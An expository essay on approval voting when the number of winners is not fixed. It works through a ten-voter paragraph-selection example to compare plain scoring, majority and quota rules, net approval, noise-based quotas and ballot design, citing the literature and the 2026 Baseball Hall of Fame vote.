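# Approval voting when the number of winners is not fixed: choosing an open-ended set of items

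## The problem: approval ballots with no fixed number of winners

In approval voting, each voter marks every option they approve of. Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn set it out in 1978 as a way to elect a single winner, the candidate with the most marks. A group can also use approval ballots to choose several things, such as the members of a committee, the papers for a conference or the paragraphs of a common text. If the group knows beforehand that it wants twelve, it can take the twelve with the most marks. Sometimes nobody knows the number beforehand, and the ballots have to determine how many options win as well as which ones.

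Kilgour (2016), in *Approval elections with a variable number of winners*, gives two common cases, electing people to a hall of fame and choosing which job candidates to interview. Faliszewski, Slinko and Talmon (2020), in *Multiwinner Rules with Variable Number of Winners*, start from a case they call "trivial but instructive", in which one person chooses alone. She selects every candidate she approves, so her judgement of each candidate determines the number of winners. When a second person votes, the two may approve different candidates and different numbers of them, so the group needs a rule for combining their ballots into one set. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual opinions into joint decisions, includes many such rules, and Kilgour's review alone covers about twenty.

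### Ballots, scores and rules

An *item* is anything the group can choose, such as a person, a proposal or a paragraph. Most papers use the word "candidate", even for items that are not people. The *pool* is the set of all items. It is *open* if people can still add to it, for example if anyone who dislikes the existing paragraphs may write another. Each voter submits an *approval ballot*, which is the set of items they approve. The *profile* is the collection of all voters' ballots. An item's *approval score* is the number of voters who approve it.

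A voting rule takes a profile and returns a *chosen set*, which the literature usually calls a committee. A *fixed-size rule* also takes a number k and returns exactly k items. A *variable-size rule* takes only the profile. Either kind can return several tied sets, and the group then needs another way to pick one.

A group that chooses approval ballots must still decide how to count them. Brams, Kilgour and Sanver (2007), in *A minimax procedure for electing committees*, take this distinction between ballot and counting rule from earlier work by Merrill and Nagel.

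A ballot and a chosen set are both subsets of the pool. A pool of m items has 2^m subsets, and in principle any of them could be the outcome, so eight items give 256 possible outcomes. Faliszewski and his co-authors let a rule return the empty set. Duddy, Piggins and Zwicker (2014), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, exclude both the empty set and the whole pool, because they have in mind teachers who sort students into a higher and a lower group, and putting everyone in one group would not separate the students.

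A 2003 election at the Game Theory Society shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Members used approval ballots to elect 12 of 24 candidates to the society's council. Of the 161 members who voted, only two cast identical ballots. The society had fixed the number of seats, so the 12 candidates with the most approvals won, although some were approved by no more than 43 per cent of voters. Brams and colleagues recounted the ballots as if the society had not fixed the number. A majority rule would have elected only the five candidates approved by more than half the voters. The minimax rule that Brams and colleagues proposed, which looks for a set of winners that is not too far from any voter's ballot, would have elected eight.

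The members knew that twelve seats were open, and 25 voters marked exactly 12 names, the most common ballot length. If they had not known the number of seats, they might have marked fewer names or more. The recount therefore compares rules on one set of ballots and is a poor guide to what an open election would have produced.

### The running example

Ten people are putting together a common text, and the pool holds eight paragraphs, P1 to P8. They vote as follows.

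| Voter | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | P7 | P8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (each) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| 6 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | ✓ | |
| 7 | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | | | |
| 8 | ✓ | | | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| 9 | ✓ | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 10 | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| **Approval score** | **9** | **7** | **6** | **5** | **4** | **3** | **2** | **1** |

The scores add up to 37, so each voter approves 3.7 paragraphs on average. Voters 1 to 5, half of the voters, vote alike. Voters 8, 9 and 10 all approve P5 and P6, which none of the first five approve. Voters 6 and 7 fall between these two groups, with voter 6 much closer to the first. Everyone except voter 10 approves P1, and only voter 10 approves P8.

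Apart from the drop of two votes after P1, the scores fall by one at every step, so no gap in the list suggests where the text should stop. P4 has approval from exactly half the voters, so small changes in how a rule treats items near the middle can decide whether it is included. One such change is whether to count ballots that approve everything. Kilgour sets aside ballots that approve all items or none, on the ground that the people who cast them are not really taking part. This is right for a fixed-size rule based on approval scores, since a ballot approving every item raises all scores by one and leaves their order unchanged. It is less clearly right when the size is not fixed. If an eleventh voter approved all eight paragraphs, P4 would have six approvals out of eleven, a majority it lacked before. The Game Theory Society's vote included one such ballot, with all 24 names marked, and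 Brams and colleagues found that the same five candidates would still have had a majority without it.

### Why the set with the most approvals is the whole pool

The obvious way to extend approval voting to several winners is to add up the approval scores of the items in each possible set and choose the set with the highest total. This works when the size of the set, k, is fixed. In the running example, the best set for k = 3 is P1, P2 and P3, with 9 + 7 + 6 = 22 approvals. Adding P4 gives the best set for k = 4, with 27 approvals, and adding P5 gives the best set for k = 5, with 31. Someone has to choose the number of paragraphs first, and the totals then determine only which ones to include.

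Without k, sets of different sizes compete with one another. The total keeps rising as paragraphs are added, from 22 to 27 to 31, until it reaches 37 with all eight, so the group chooses them all.

Whatever the ballots, no set has a higher total than the whole pool. Adding an item to a set raises the total by that item's approval score, which is a count of voters and so can't be negative. If every item has at least one approval, the whole pool is the only winner. Kilgour gives an example with four voters and three candidates. One voter approves only the first candidate, two approve the first and second, and one approves the first and third, so the scores are 4, 2 and 1. If exactly two candidates must win, the first and second do, with a total of 6. If any set may win, all three do, with a total of 7, although three of the four voters did not approve the third candidate. Kilgour concludes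 that nobody should use plain approval scoring when the number of winners is not fixed.

In the running example, P8 gets into the text even though only voter 10 of the ten voters approved it. An open pool makes this worse, because anyone can write a paragraph and get it into the text by approving it on their own ballot, so the vote would filter out only paragraphs that their own writers do not approve.

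More elaborate scoring procedures often have the same defect. Kilgour ran sixteen of them on his four ballots. Four returned all three candidates outright, and another three had the full set among several tied winners. One of the four is satisfaction approval voting, in which each voter divides a single vote equally among the items they approve. Every approval still adds to a set's score, and nothing subtracts from it. Lackner and Skowron (2022), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, make the same point about Thiele methods, a large family of fixed-size rules that includes proportional approval voting. These rules credit a voter for each approved item in the chosen set, typically with less credit for each additional one. The credit is never negative, so the complete set always reaches the maximum score.

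A variable-size rule that scores sets therefore needs a penalty for including an item or for the size of the set. Net approval, for example, subtracts the number of voters who did not approve an item from the number who did. Other rules don't use total scores for sets, and instead find a cut-off in the list of item scores or select the smallest set that meets some condition. Much of the difference among the rules is in what limits the size of the set, and how strongly.

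### A short history

In 2004 Fishburn, who had worked with Brams on the single-winner method, published a paper with Pekeč on choosing committees by approval ballot. They proposed that a group first list its *admissible sets*, the sets that are allowed to win. If only sets with exactly k items are admissible, the election has a fixed size, so fixed-size elections are a special case. Under their rule, a voter supports a set if he or she approves enough of its members, where the number required may depend on the set's size. The set with the most supporters wins. Faliszewski and his co-authors regard this paper as the pioneering one, though they note with some surprise that it analyzed the difficulty of computing the rules only for fixed-size elections.

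At about the same time, Brams, Kilgour and Sanver were studying committee elections. They called an election *endogenous* if any subset of the candidates could win and *restricted* if some subsets could not, and they treated the endogenous case as the basic one. Their majority rule, which elects every candidate approved by at least half of the voters, was among the first formal procedures for selecting a group of qualified candidates.

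Kilgour proposed the net approval score in a 2010 handbook chapter and returned to the subject in the 2016 review, where he calls these "VNW elections", for variable number of winners. The review leaves aside elections that aim at proportional representation. Its typical cases are honours and shortlists, where voters judge merit and no group claims a share of the seats.

Duddy and colleagues arrive at the same problem through a classroom example. Each teacher divides the students into a higher and a lower ability group, of whatever sizes seem right, and the school needs one common division. Duddy and colleagues point out that each teacher's division is formally the same as an approval ballot. But the school wants the best place to divide the class, whereas approval voting would be enough if it only wanted to find the best student. The "mean rule" they propose divides the class at the average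 score.

Computer scientists joined this work in 2017. Faliszewski, Slinko and Talmon (2018), in *The Complexity of Multiwinner Voting Rules with Variable Number of Winners*, worked out whether a computer can quickly find the winning sets under each known rule, and simulated elections to see how large those sets tend to be. They described the field as still identifying rules and gathering basic knowledge about them. Later authors have studied shortlisting, and one group has treated approval ballots as noisy evidence about a correct selection that the voters are trying to find.

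Approval voting without a fixed number of winners is still a small part of research on multi-winner voting. Lackner and Skowron define multi-winner voting in the first sentence of their preface as the selection of a fixed-size set, and they use that definition throughout the book. They cover the open case in one two-paragraph subsection of a chapter on related formalisms. Newer work also fixes the size. *Pareto Optimality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) describes the committee as "a fixed number of candidates", and *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) includes the size k in the definition of an election.

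One likely reason is that much recent research concerns proportionality, the idea that a group of like-minded voters should influence the outcome according to its size. Two-thirds of the voters can claim two of three seats, but it is much less clear what they are entitled to when the number of seats is not fixed. Freeman and colleagues, among others, have since looked for proportionality guarantees that make sense in that case.

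## First decisions: what the set is for and what the ballot asks

Before comparing voting rules, a group has to decide what the chosen set is for and what voters may put on the ballot. A rule that works well for an honours list can be a poor choice for a code of conduct, even if the ballots are identical.

### What the set is for

Often the group wants only the best items. Faliszewski and colleagues describe honours degrees as an implicit vote, in which each criterion counts as a voter that approves the students who meet it, and a student might need to meet five criteria out of six. In elections to the Baseball Hall of Fame, baseball writers each vote for up to ten players, and a player gets in with votes from at least 75 per cent of the writers. Whether one student or player qualifies need not depend on how the others did.

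Teachers who divide a class into two groups by ability want students of similar ability in each, so a method for this task treats the chosen and remaining items symmetrically. In *Approval-Based Shortlisting*, Lackner and Maly (2022) think such methods are generally a poor fit for shortlists, because a shortlist should usually be a small part of the pool.

Officials revising a regulation may want a focus group that covers the whole range of opinions, so that every citizen has someone in it who could speak for them. The members voice concerns and don't decide anything, so the number holding each opinion need not match its share of the population, and a smaller group is better.

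Proportions do matter for a buffet. If a third of the guests eat only vegetarian food, it seems fair for about a third of the dishes to be vegetarian. A code of conduct differs from all of these because everyone has to follow even the parts they voted against.

*Selecting Interlacing Committees* (2025) gives the usual measures for two of these aims when the size is fixed. Excellence is measured by the total number of approvals the chosen items received, and diversity by the number of voters who approve at least one of them. For proportionality, researchers typically state conditions that a set must meet instead of giving it a score. In the running example, P1 and P2 have the most approvals of any pair, 16, but voter 10 approves neither. P1 and P5 have only 13 approvals, but every voter approves at least one of them.

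Lackner and Skowron give an example in which three aims lead to three different sets, all of which they call sensible. Of 100 voters, 66 approve a, b and c, 33 approve d, and one approves e. For three winners, the set with the most approvals is a, b and c, while choosing a, d and e gives every voter at least one winner they approve. The proportional choice is a, b and d, since about two-thirds of the voters then approve two of the three winners.

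### A menu or a binding text

*Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) contrasts a buffet with a code of conduct. Guests at a buffet can ignore dishes they dislike, so it is enough that everyone finds something good on the menu. The code of conduct is a set of ten binding guidelines for supervising PhD students in a university department. A group of staff who like three of the guidelines still have to follow the other seven. The paper argues that in such cases it may matter more to keep out guidelines that a group strongly rejects than to include ones it likes.

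Suppose the common text in the running example consists of P1 to P5, and voter 10 approves only P5. If these were five items on a menu, voter 10 would gain one and ignore the other four. A binding text also subjects voter 10 to the four paragraphs they don't approve. If each of those harms voter 10 as much as an approved paragraph benefits them, the net benefit is 1 − 4 = −3, and voter 10 would be better off with no text.

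Shared playlists are binding in this sense too, since everyone hears every song. So are joint statements, but Aziz and colleagues also worry that if the participants are strongly polarized, a rule that gives each group its share of favourite points may put contradictory points into the same statement. They propose letting a group veto a number of items in proportion to its size, though their rules use ranked ballots and a fixed number of winners.

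Some cases fall in between. *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues, 2026) mentions a playground in Warsaw that won funding in a participatory budget, where residents vote on how to spend public money. Nobody has to use a playground, so it looks like an item on a menu, but residents of the housing estate protested against building it.

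### Why picking the best conflicts with proportional shares

Lackner and Maly state the aim of picking the best as an axiom, a condition that a rule must meet on every profile. Their axiom, *Efficiency*, requires a rule that chooses an item to also choose every item with a strictly higher approval score.

In the running example, P3 has six approvals and P5 has four, so any text that contains P5 must also contain P3. The same is true of P1, P2 and P4, which also score higher than P5. Since the eight scores are all different, Efficiency leaves only nine of the 256 possible sets: the empty set, P1 alone, P1 and P2, and so on down the list to the whole pool. The rule only has to decide how far down the list to go.

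Now suppose the text has room for three paragraphs. Choosing for efficiency selects P1, P2 and P3. Voters 1 to 6 approve all three, voter 7 approves two, voters 8 and 9 approve one each, and voter 10 approves none. Voters 7 to 10 all approve P5. They make up 40% of the electorate, which would entitle them to 1.2 of the three paragraphs.

Proportional approval voting chooses P5, with four approvals, over P3, with six, which violates Efficiency. Under this rule a voter's first approved paragraph counts 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. If P5 replaces P3, voters 1 to 6 each lose their third paragraph, for a total loss of 6 × 1/3 = 2. Voter 7 gains a third paragraph (1/3), voters 8 and 9 each gain a second (1/2 each), and voter 10 gains a first (1), for a total gain of 2 1/3.

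One can object that voters 7, 8 and 9 also approve P1 and so already have something in the text. The strength of their claim to P5 depends on whether P1 counts towards their share. The conflict would be plainer if these three had not approved P1 and voter 7 had not approved P2 either. P1, P2 and P3 would then have six approvals each, and P5 would still have four. An efficient text of three paragraphs would leave four of the ten voters with nothing, although they all approve P5.

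When the size is open, a rule can admit P5 without violating Efficiency by making the text longer, but it then has to admit P3 and P4 too. Voters 7 to 10, whom P5 was meant to help, approve neither of these. The additions do no harm on a menu, but in a binding text they give those voters two more paragraphs they didn't approve.

Lackner and Maly accept that their axiom rules out proportional rules. They describe it as fairness to the candidates, whereas proportionality is fairness to the voters. They also treat approval scores as rough measures of quality, and under reasonable assumptions the highest-scoring items are the most likely to be the best. Voters have some reason to want Efficiency too, since if a set satisfies it, no other set of the same size could give one voter more approved items without giving another voter fewer.

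These are good reasons for an award shortlist, where a book that loses its place to one with fewer votes has been treated unfairly. They seem weaker for a common text. A paragraph has no claim to fair treatment, though its author may. The argument from quality depends on voters judging the same thing with some error, but they may want different texts.

### What a blank means

An approval is fairly clear, but a blank can mean several things. Rey and Maly (2023), in *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*, call approval ballots "semantically weak" because a blank may mean rejection or indifference. It may also mean that the voter never looked at the item. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) therefore distinguishes candidates a voter has rejected from those the voter has not evaluated, and a long list is likely to leave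 some unevaluated.

When the number of winners is open, the meaning of a blank helps determine how many items get in. Suppose each approval adds 1 to an item's score and each blank subtracts w. An item approved by a of n voters then has a positive score if a > w(n − a), or equivalently a/n > w/(1 + w). In the running example, different values of w produce very different texts.

| Weight of a blank | Share of approvals needed | Chosen paragraphs |
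|---|---|---|
| 0 (indifference) | above zero | P1 to P8 |
| 1/2 | more than 1/3 | P1 to P5 |
| 1 (disapproval) | more than 1/2 | P1 to P3, with P4 exactly at zero |
| 2 | more than 2/3 | P1 and P2 |

Faliszewski and colleagues discuss the double weight in the last row. They cite missing information or the lack of a firm opinion as reasons to count approvals and blanks differently. Those reasons support weights below 1.

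If a blank means "not read", no weight is quite right, because the voter should drop out of the count for that item. Suppose two of the five voters who left P4 blank had never read it. P4 would then have five approvals from eight readers, or 62.5 per cent. But if only voter 10 had read P8, it would have 100 per cent approval from a single reader, so the group would need a minimum number of readers before it could trust such a figure.

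### Which marks to allow

The group can remove some of the ambiguity by letting voters approve, disapprove or abstain. Kraiczy and colleagues illustrate this with an election of ten winners from 27 candidates. Sixty voters approve the seven candidates in group B and the ten in group C. The other forty approve the ten candidates in group A, disapprove of group B and are neutral about group C. On a plain approval ballot, the forty leave both B and C blank, so all 17 of those candidates have 60 approvals, and a tie-break may elect all seven from B, whom the forty oppose. If voters can also disapprove, net approval is 60 for each candidate in C, 40 in A and 20 in B, so all ten winners come from C.

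That spares the forty the candidates they oppose, but it still elects nobody they approve. Kraiczy and colleagues see two defensible answers to how many places the forty should get. They may deserve four whether or not B wins, or they may deserve fewer if B is kept out, because blocking B uses some of their influence. A group that uses this ballot for a binding text has to choose between these answers, because keeping a paragraph out can matter as much as getting one in.

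The online discussion platform Pol.is uses this kind of ballot. The AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project also used it when they asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on principles for an AI system. Many platforms that collect negative votes rank items by net approval.

Abstentions bring back part of the problem, because writers could again vote their own paragraphs into the text. *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (2023) warns that a candidate whom only supporters know will get a positive net score and could even win. For example, if voter 10 approved P8 and the other nine abstained, P8 would have a net score of +1. The paper proposes replacing the three marks with strong approval, weak approval and no explicit approval, putting unknown candidates in the lowest grade, and requiring at least weak approval from a majority.

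Voters also behave differently when they can give a negative mark. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 2,340 voters at the 2012 French presidential election. Some graded the candidates −1, 0 or 1 and others 0, 1 or 2. Voters used the two scales differently, even though the second is the first with one added to each grade, and the difference varied from candidate to candidate. A blank counted as 0 on both scales, which is the middle grade on the first and the lowest on the second.

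At the 2017 election, Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, removed that complication by counting a blank as the lowest grade and telling voters so. Negative grades still hurt polarizing candidates and generally helped minor candidates at the expense of major ones. Counting blanks as the middle grade would have raised the scores of candidates who provoke rejection, dramatically for Marine Le Pen, because many voters had rejected her by leaving her line blank. Both experiments concerned well-publicized elections with a single winner, so they are indirect evidence about voting on paragraphs, but they suggest that a group should print the meaning of a blank on the ballot.

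Many organizers cap the number of marks instead. Rey and Maly note that a blank then has a more definite meaning, which is that the item is not among the voter's top choices. In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) list caps of 3 projects in Rome, 5 in Montreal and 15 in Warsaw. They also tested the effect of a cap on 180 students in Zurich, who voted on the same 24 projects in six formats. With no cap, the students marked 10.6 projects on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7. When they had to pick exactly five, 82 per cent chose all five from the projects they marked without a cap or, if they marked fewer than five, kept all of those.

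Without a cap, the projects' shares of the total vote were more even, so the strongest projects stood out less. The students rated the uncapped ballot the easiest but recommended it least, mostly because it gave them no way to show priorities. They all used the formats in the same order, which may have affected the comparison. In the experiment in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (2023), voters found a capped approval ballot easier than rankings or points, but the experiment did not include uncapped approval.

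Long ballots seem to deter voters less than one might expect. Gelauff and Goel (2024), in *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, analyzed 124 official ballots from budget votes, mostly in American cities. Voters spent more time on ballots with more projects or more choices to make, but they were no more likely to abandon them. The data do not show how carefully voters read the projects they left blank.

A cap on how many items each voter may mark also limits how many items can win, which matters little when the number of winners is fixed but matters more in an open-size vote. If each voter may mark at most t items and an item needs approval from a share q of the voters, at most t/q items can get in, whatever the voters think of the rest. The Hall of Fame's limit of ten marks and threshold of 75 per cent allow at most 13 new members per vote. In the running example, if each voter could mark only three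 paragraphs and dropped the last one on their list, P4 would fall from five approvals to none, below P5 and even P8, although no one had changed their mind about it.

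## Judging each item on its own: majority, quotas and net approval

The simplest way to avoid choosing the whole pool is to judge each item separately and accept it only if enough voters approve it. Under *majority rule*, an item gets in if at least half of the voters approve it, or more than half in the strict version. A *quota rule* uses some other share instead of half. Lackner and Maly call these threshold rules and count them as one of the two prevalent methods in real shortlisting. The other is to take a fixed number of top scorers.

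*Net approval* gives nearly the same result as majority rule. An item's score is the number of voters who approved it minus the number who did not, so an item with *a* approvals from *n* voters scores 2*a* − *n*. A set's score is the sum of its items' scores. The highest-scoring set therefore includes every item approved by more than half the voters and excludes every item approved by fewer than half. An item approved by exactly half scores zero, so including it does not change the total.

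Giving each blank the weight w amounts to a quota of w/(1 + w), so counting blanks twice gives a quota of two-thirds and counting them three times gives a quota of three-quarters. The running example then looks like this.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | P7 | P8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Net approval | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 | −8 |
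| Blanks counted double | 7 | 1 | −2 | −5 | −8 | −11 | −14 | −17 |
| Blanks counted three times | 6 | −2 | −6 | −10 | −14 | −18 | −22 | −26 |

Raising the quota from two-thirds to 75 per cent removes P2 and leaves only P1. P4 has a net approval of zero, so the text of P1, P2 and P3 scores 14 with or without it, and the net approval rule returns both versions. If several items each had the approval of exactly half the voters, every combination of them would tie, so it is wise to settle in advance whether to include such items. In their simulations, Faliszewski and colleagues measure the smallest of the tied sets, which amounts to leaving these items out.

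Quota rules judge each item independently, which suits tasks such as awarding honours degrees. Net approval does the same as long as every blank has the same weight, but Faliszewski and colleagues show that this can fail if the penalty for a voter's second unwanted item differs from the penalty for the first.

### The set closest to the ballots

A ballot and a chosen set are both sets of items, and the *Hamming distance* between two sets is the number of items that are in exactly one of them. If the text is P1, P2 and P3, voter 7, who approves P1, P2 and P5, is at distance 2, because the text includes P3, which they don't approve, and omits P5, which they do. One could choose the set with the smallest total distance to all the ballots. Kilgour notes that this procedure always picks the same sets as net approval, although the two look very different.

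The proof takes a few lines. Let S be the chosen set and V one voter's ballot.

- The distance between them is the number of items in S but not in V, plus the number in V but not in S.
- The number in V but not in S equals the size of V minus the number of items in both.
- So the distance equals the size of V, minus the items in both, plus the items in S that the voter does not approve. The last two terms together are minus the voter's net approval of S.
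- Summed over all voters, the distances equal the total number of approvals on all ballots minus the net approval of S.

The total number of approvals does not depend on S, so the set with the highest net approval has the smallest sum of distances. In the running example, the total is 37 and the net approval of P1, P2 and P3 is 14, so the sum of distances is 37 − 14 = 23. Adding up the distances directly also gives 23, with 1 for each of voters 1 to 6 and 2, 4, 5 and 6 for voters 7 to 10. Adding P4 brings the text one step closer to voters 1 to 5 and takes it one step further from the other five, so the sum stays the same and the two sets tie.

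The equivalence shows that majority rule counts an unwanted paragraph in the text as exactly as bad as a wanted paragraph left out. A two-thirds quota minimizes the same sum with each unwanted paragraph counted twice. The sum does not show how unevenly the distances are spread across voters. For example, voter 10 disagrees with the majority text on six of the eight paragraphs.

### Why voters can mark what they like

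Item-by-item rules also have a strategic advantage. In *Voting by Committees*, Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991) asked which rules never reward a voter for misstating their preferences. Their "committees" are groups of voters, not sets of chosen objects. Each object has its own list of winning coalitions and is chosen if everyone in one of those coalitions supports it. The lists are monotone, so a winning coalition that gains a member still wins. A quota rule is the special case in which any coalition of at least a given size wins, with the same size for every object.

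The theorem assumes that preferences are *separable*, meaning that an object is good or bad for a voter regardless of which others get in. The voting-by-committees rules are then exactly the rules under which every subset of the objects can be the outcome and no voter can ever gain by misrepresenting their preferences.

Under a quota, voter 1's mark on P4 affects only whether P4 gets in. If voter 1 likes P4 whatever else the text contains, marking it can help and cannot hurt, so voting honestly is in voter 1's interest. This may not hold when the number of winners is fixed. If the text must have exactly three paragraphs, P3 beats P4 to the last place by six approvals to five. If voter 1 likes both but prefers P4, voter 1 could create a tie by leaving P3 blank.

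Separability is a strong assumption when the items are paragraphs. Suppose voter 6 thinks that P2 and P3 make the same point and wants one of them but not both. Under a strict majority, P2 passes without voter 6's approval, because six of the other nine voters approve it. P3 has five approvals from the others, so it passes only if voter 6 approves it too. Voter 6 should therefore leave P3 blank, but should approve it if P2 were about to fail. This means voter 6's best ballot depends on how they expect the others to vote. The same problem arises for a voter who wants a definition only if the rule that uses it gets in. Contradictory items add another problem, because the group can't accept every subset of the pool.

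The theorem also doesn't determine which quota to use. A quota of one approval satisfies it too, although that quota admits all eight paragraphs, including P8.

### Votes as noisy evidence

A different argument does lead to a particular quota. Suppose some items truly belong in the set, such as the teams that appear in a photograph, and voters try to recognize them but make mistakes. *Multi-winner Approval Voting Goes Epistemic* (Allouche, Lang and Yger, 2022) works out which set is most likely given the ballots. In the simplest case of its model, each voter has probability p of approving an item that belongs and a lower probability q of approving one that doesn't, and all these decisions are independent.

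An approval is then p/q times as likely if the item belongs as if it doesn't, and a blank is (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as likely. Multiply these ratios over all the voters. If the item had an even chance of belonging to begin with, it probably belongs when the product is above 1. Taking logarithms turns this into a quota:

a/n > ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] / ln[p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p))]

| Approves an item that belongs (p) | Approves an item that doesn't (q) | Quota |
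|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 73% |

In the first row, voters are equally prone to both kinds of error, and the most likely set is the majority set. This set also has the smallest summed *Hamming distance* to the ballots. *Evaluating approval-based multiwinner voting in terms of robustness to noise* (2020) shows that with equal error rates, each additional step of summed distance multiplies the probability of the ballots by (1 − p)/p. With p = 0.7, the ten ballots are (3/7)², or about 18 per cent, as probable if the correct text is P1 and P2 (distance 25) as they are if it is P1, P2 and P3 (distance 23).

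When voters approve few items, as in the third row, each approval is strong evidence and a quota of about a quarter is enough. When they approve freely, the quota should be high. In this model, a group that fears bad inclusions, or thinks that few items in the pool are any good, needs a noticeably higher quota only if it is small. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, an item that had an even chance of belonging beforehand needs six approvals from ten voters. If only one item in ten belongs, it needs eight, and only P1 qualifies. With a thousand voters, the same change raises the requirement only from 554 approvals to 556.

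That result depends heavily on voters judging independently. A thousand people who read the same bad review will make the same mistake, so counting them as a thousand independent judgments overstates the evidence. *When is voting optimal?* (2015) calls the conditions under which simple majority, weighted majority or weighted supermajority voting is the best decision rule "very stringent".

A group seldom knows p and q either. Allouche and colleagues estimate them from the ballots, separately for each voter. Their algorithm guesses the true sets, uses the guess to estimate how reliable each voter is, revises the guess, and repeats until nothing changes. They tested it on a quiz in which 76 people marked which of five football teams they could spot in each of 15 match photographs. It was more accurate than a majority rule adapted to the task, and more accurate still when given the information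 that each photograph showed one or two teams. The method learns most when the same people judge many questions and the answers can be checked, and a single vote on paragraphs meets neither condition.

*Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?* (Procaccia and Shah, 2015) gives some support for simple counting. It examines when the item with the most approvals is also the one most likely to be the best, if each voter approves the top k items of a noisy ranking. The answer depends on how the noise is modelled, because a count ignores which items a voter approved together. The paper also tests counting on two sets of real judgements, in which people ordered images by number of dots or puzzle positions by distance from the solution. A rule fitted to 90 per cent of the data was at most 4.5 per cent more accurate than counting. These results concern finding one best item, so they support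 ordering paragraphs by approvals but do not show how many to choose.

### Should short ballots count for more?

In the evidential model, a voter who approves good and bad items equally often should get no weight. A single ballot doesn't show this directly, but its length may be a clue. *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (Allouche, Lang and Yger, 2021) gives the example of people who hear a speech and have to identify the language. Someone who marks Arabic and Hebrew probably knows more than someone who marks Arabic, Hebrew, Persian and Turkish.

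They tested this on three sets of image questions, each with one correct answer among six or eight options. An item picked at random from a ballot was less likely to be correct the more items the ballot marked, so ballot length did carry information about accuracy. Weighting each ballot by one divided by its length gave slightly better answers than plain counting, especially with few voters. A second scheme estimates each voter's reliability from the ballot's length. With six options, it gives a two-mark ballot a positive weight and a three-mark ballot no weight, while a four-mark ballot counts against the items on it. This scheme clearly improved accuracy on two of the datasets but not on the third.

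In the running example, P4 and P5 tie if each approval counts as one over the number of marks on its ballot. P4 has five approvals, all from four-mark ballots, for a total of 5/4. P5 has three approvals from three-mark ballots and one from a four-mark ballot, which also total 5/4.

I would be wary of carrying this over to paragraphs.

A long ballot is a sign of doubt when there is one correct answer, but when the number of good items is open, it may only mean that the voter found many of them good. Allouche and colleagues name two ways the method can fail even with one correct answer. Voters may mark a single option without knowing anything, and confident amateurs may outweigh hesitant experts. The weights also remove the strategic advantage of quotas, because each extra mark weakens a voter's other marks.

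### The Baseball Hall of Fame

The best-known quota election is the Baseball Writers' Association of America's annual vote for the National Baseball Hall of Fame. Each voter may name up to ten players, and the quota is 75 per cent of ballots. The Hall's *BBWAA Election Rules* forbid write-in votes, and a six-member screening committee prepares the list of candidates. A player can stay on the list for up to ten years if he is named on at least five per cent of ballots each time.

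For the 2026 election the writers cast 425 ballots on 27 candidates, so a player needed 319 votes. According to the National Baseball Hall of Fame's *Carlos Beltrán, Andruw Jones Elected to Hall of Fame by BBWAA* (2026), Beltrán received 358 (84.2 per cent) and Jones 333 (78.4 per cent). Chase Utley came third with 251 (59.1 per cent) and Andy Pettitte fourth with 206 (48.5 per cent). A two-thirds quota would have elected the same two players, and a majority rule would have added Utley. Excluding the 11 blank ballots would have lowered the quota to 311 votes, and Pettitte would still have fallen two votes short of a strict majority.

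The average ballot held 5.77 names, and 20.9 per cent of the writers used all ten places, so the limit may have mattered to them. A writer who thinks eleven players deserve election has to leave one off, and it makes sense to leave off a player who will win anyway or has no chance, so honest marking is no longer always best.

The two winners' vote shares are hard to square with the idea that votes are independent signs of a fixed truth. AP's *Carlos Beltrán and Andruw Jones elected to baseball's Hall of Fame* (2026) gives Beltrán's share in successive years as 46.5, 57.1, 70.3 and 84.2 per cent. Jones had only 7.3 per cent in 2018, according to the National Baseball Hall of Fame's *Center of Attention* (2026). Both men had already retired, so their playing records did not change over those years. The baseball writers who vote may have corrected an early mistake, changed their standards or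 found room on their ballots once other players had left the list.

Repeated votes make a high quota easier to defend, because the writers can reconsider a player they passed over but do not vote again on one they have elected. Utley gets another chance on the 2027 ballot, whose result is due on 19 January.

### Two objections

The first objection to any quota is that the number is arbitrary. The baseball writer Joe Posnanski thinks the Hall of Fame picked 75 per cent "out of thin air" and could as easily have chosen two-thirds, 80 or 90. Strict majority is easier to justify than most quotas because it weighs the two kinds of error equally, but a group that thinks one error is worse has no obvious quota to use instead. How much the exact quota matters depends on the votes. In the 2026 Hall of Fame election, any quota from 60 to 78 per cent would have elected the same two players. In the running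 example, where the scores fall by one or two at every step, almost any change of quota adds or removes a paragraph. The size of the set can also change sharply when there are many voters and the items have similar support.

The more serious objection is that a majority can decide every item. Suppose an eleventh person joins the running example and votes like voters 1 to 5. These six are now a strict majority, so the text will be P1 to P4, exactly as they voted, whatever the other five do. Even if the other five, 45 per cent of the group, all marked P5 and P6, neither would be included.

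Majority support for each item also doesn't ensure that most voters like the resulting set. Suppose five voters are deciding which of three paragraphs to include in a text. Two voters approve all three paragraphs, and the other three approve only one paragraph each, all different. Every paragraph is included with three approvals out of five, but three of the five voters disapprove of two of the three paragraphs.

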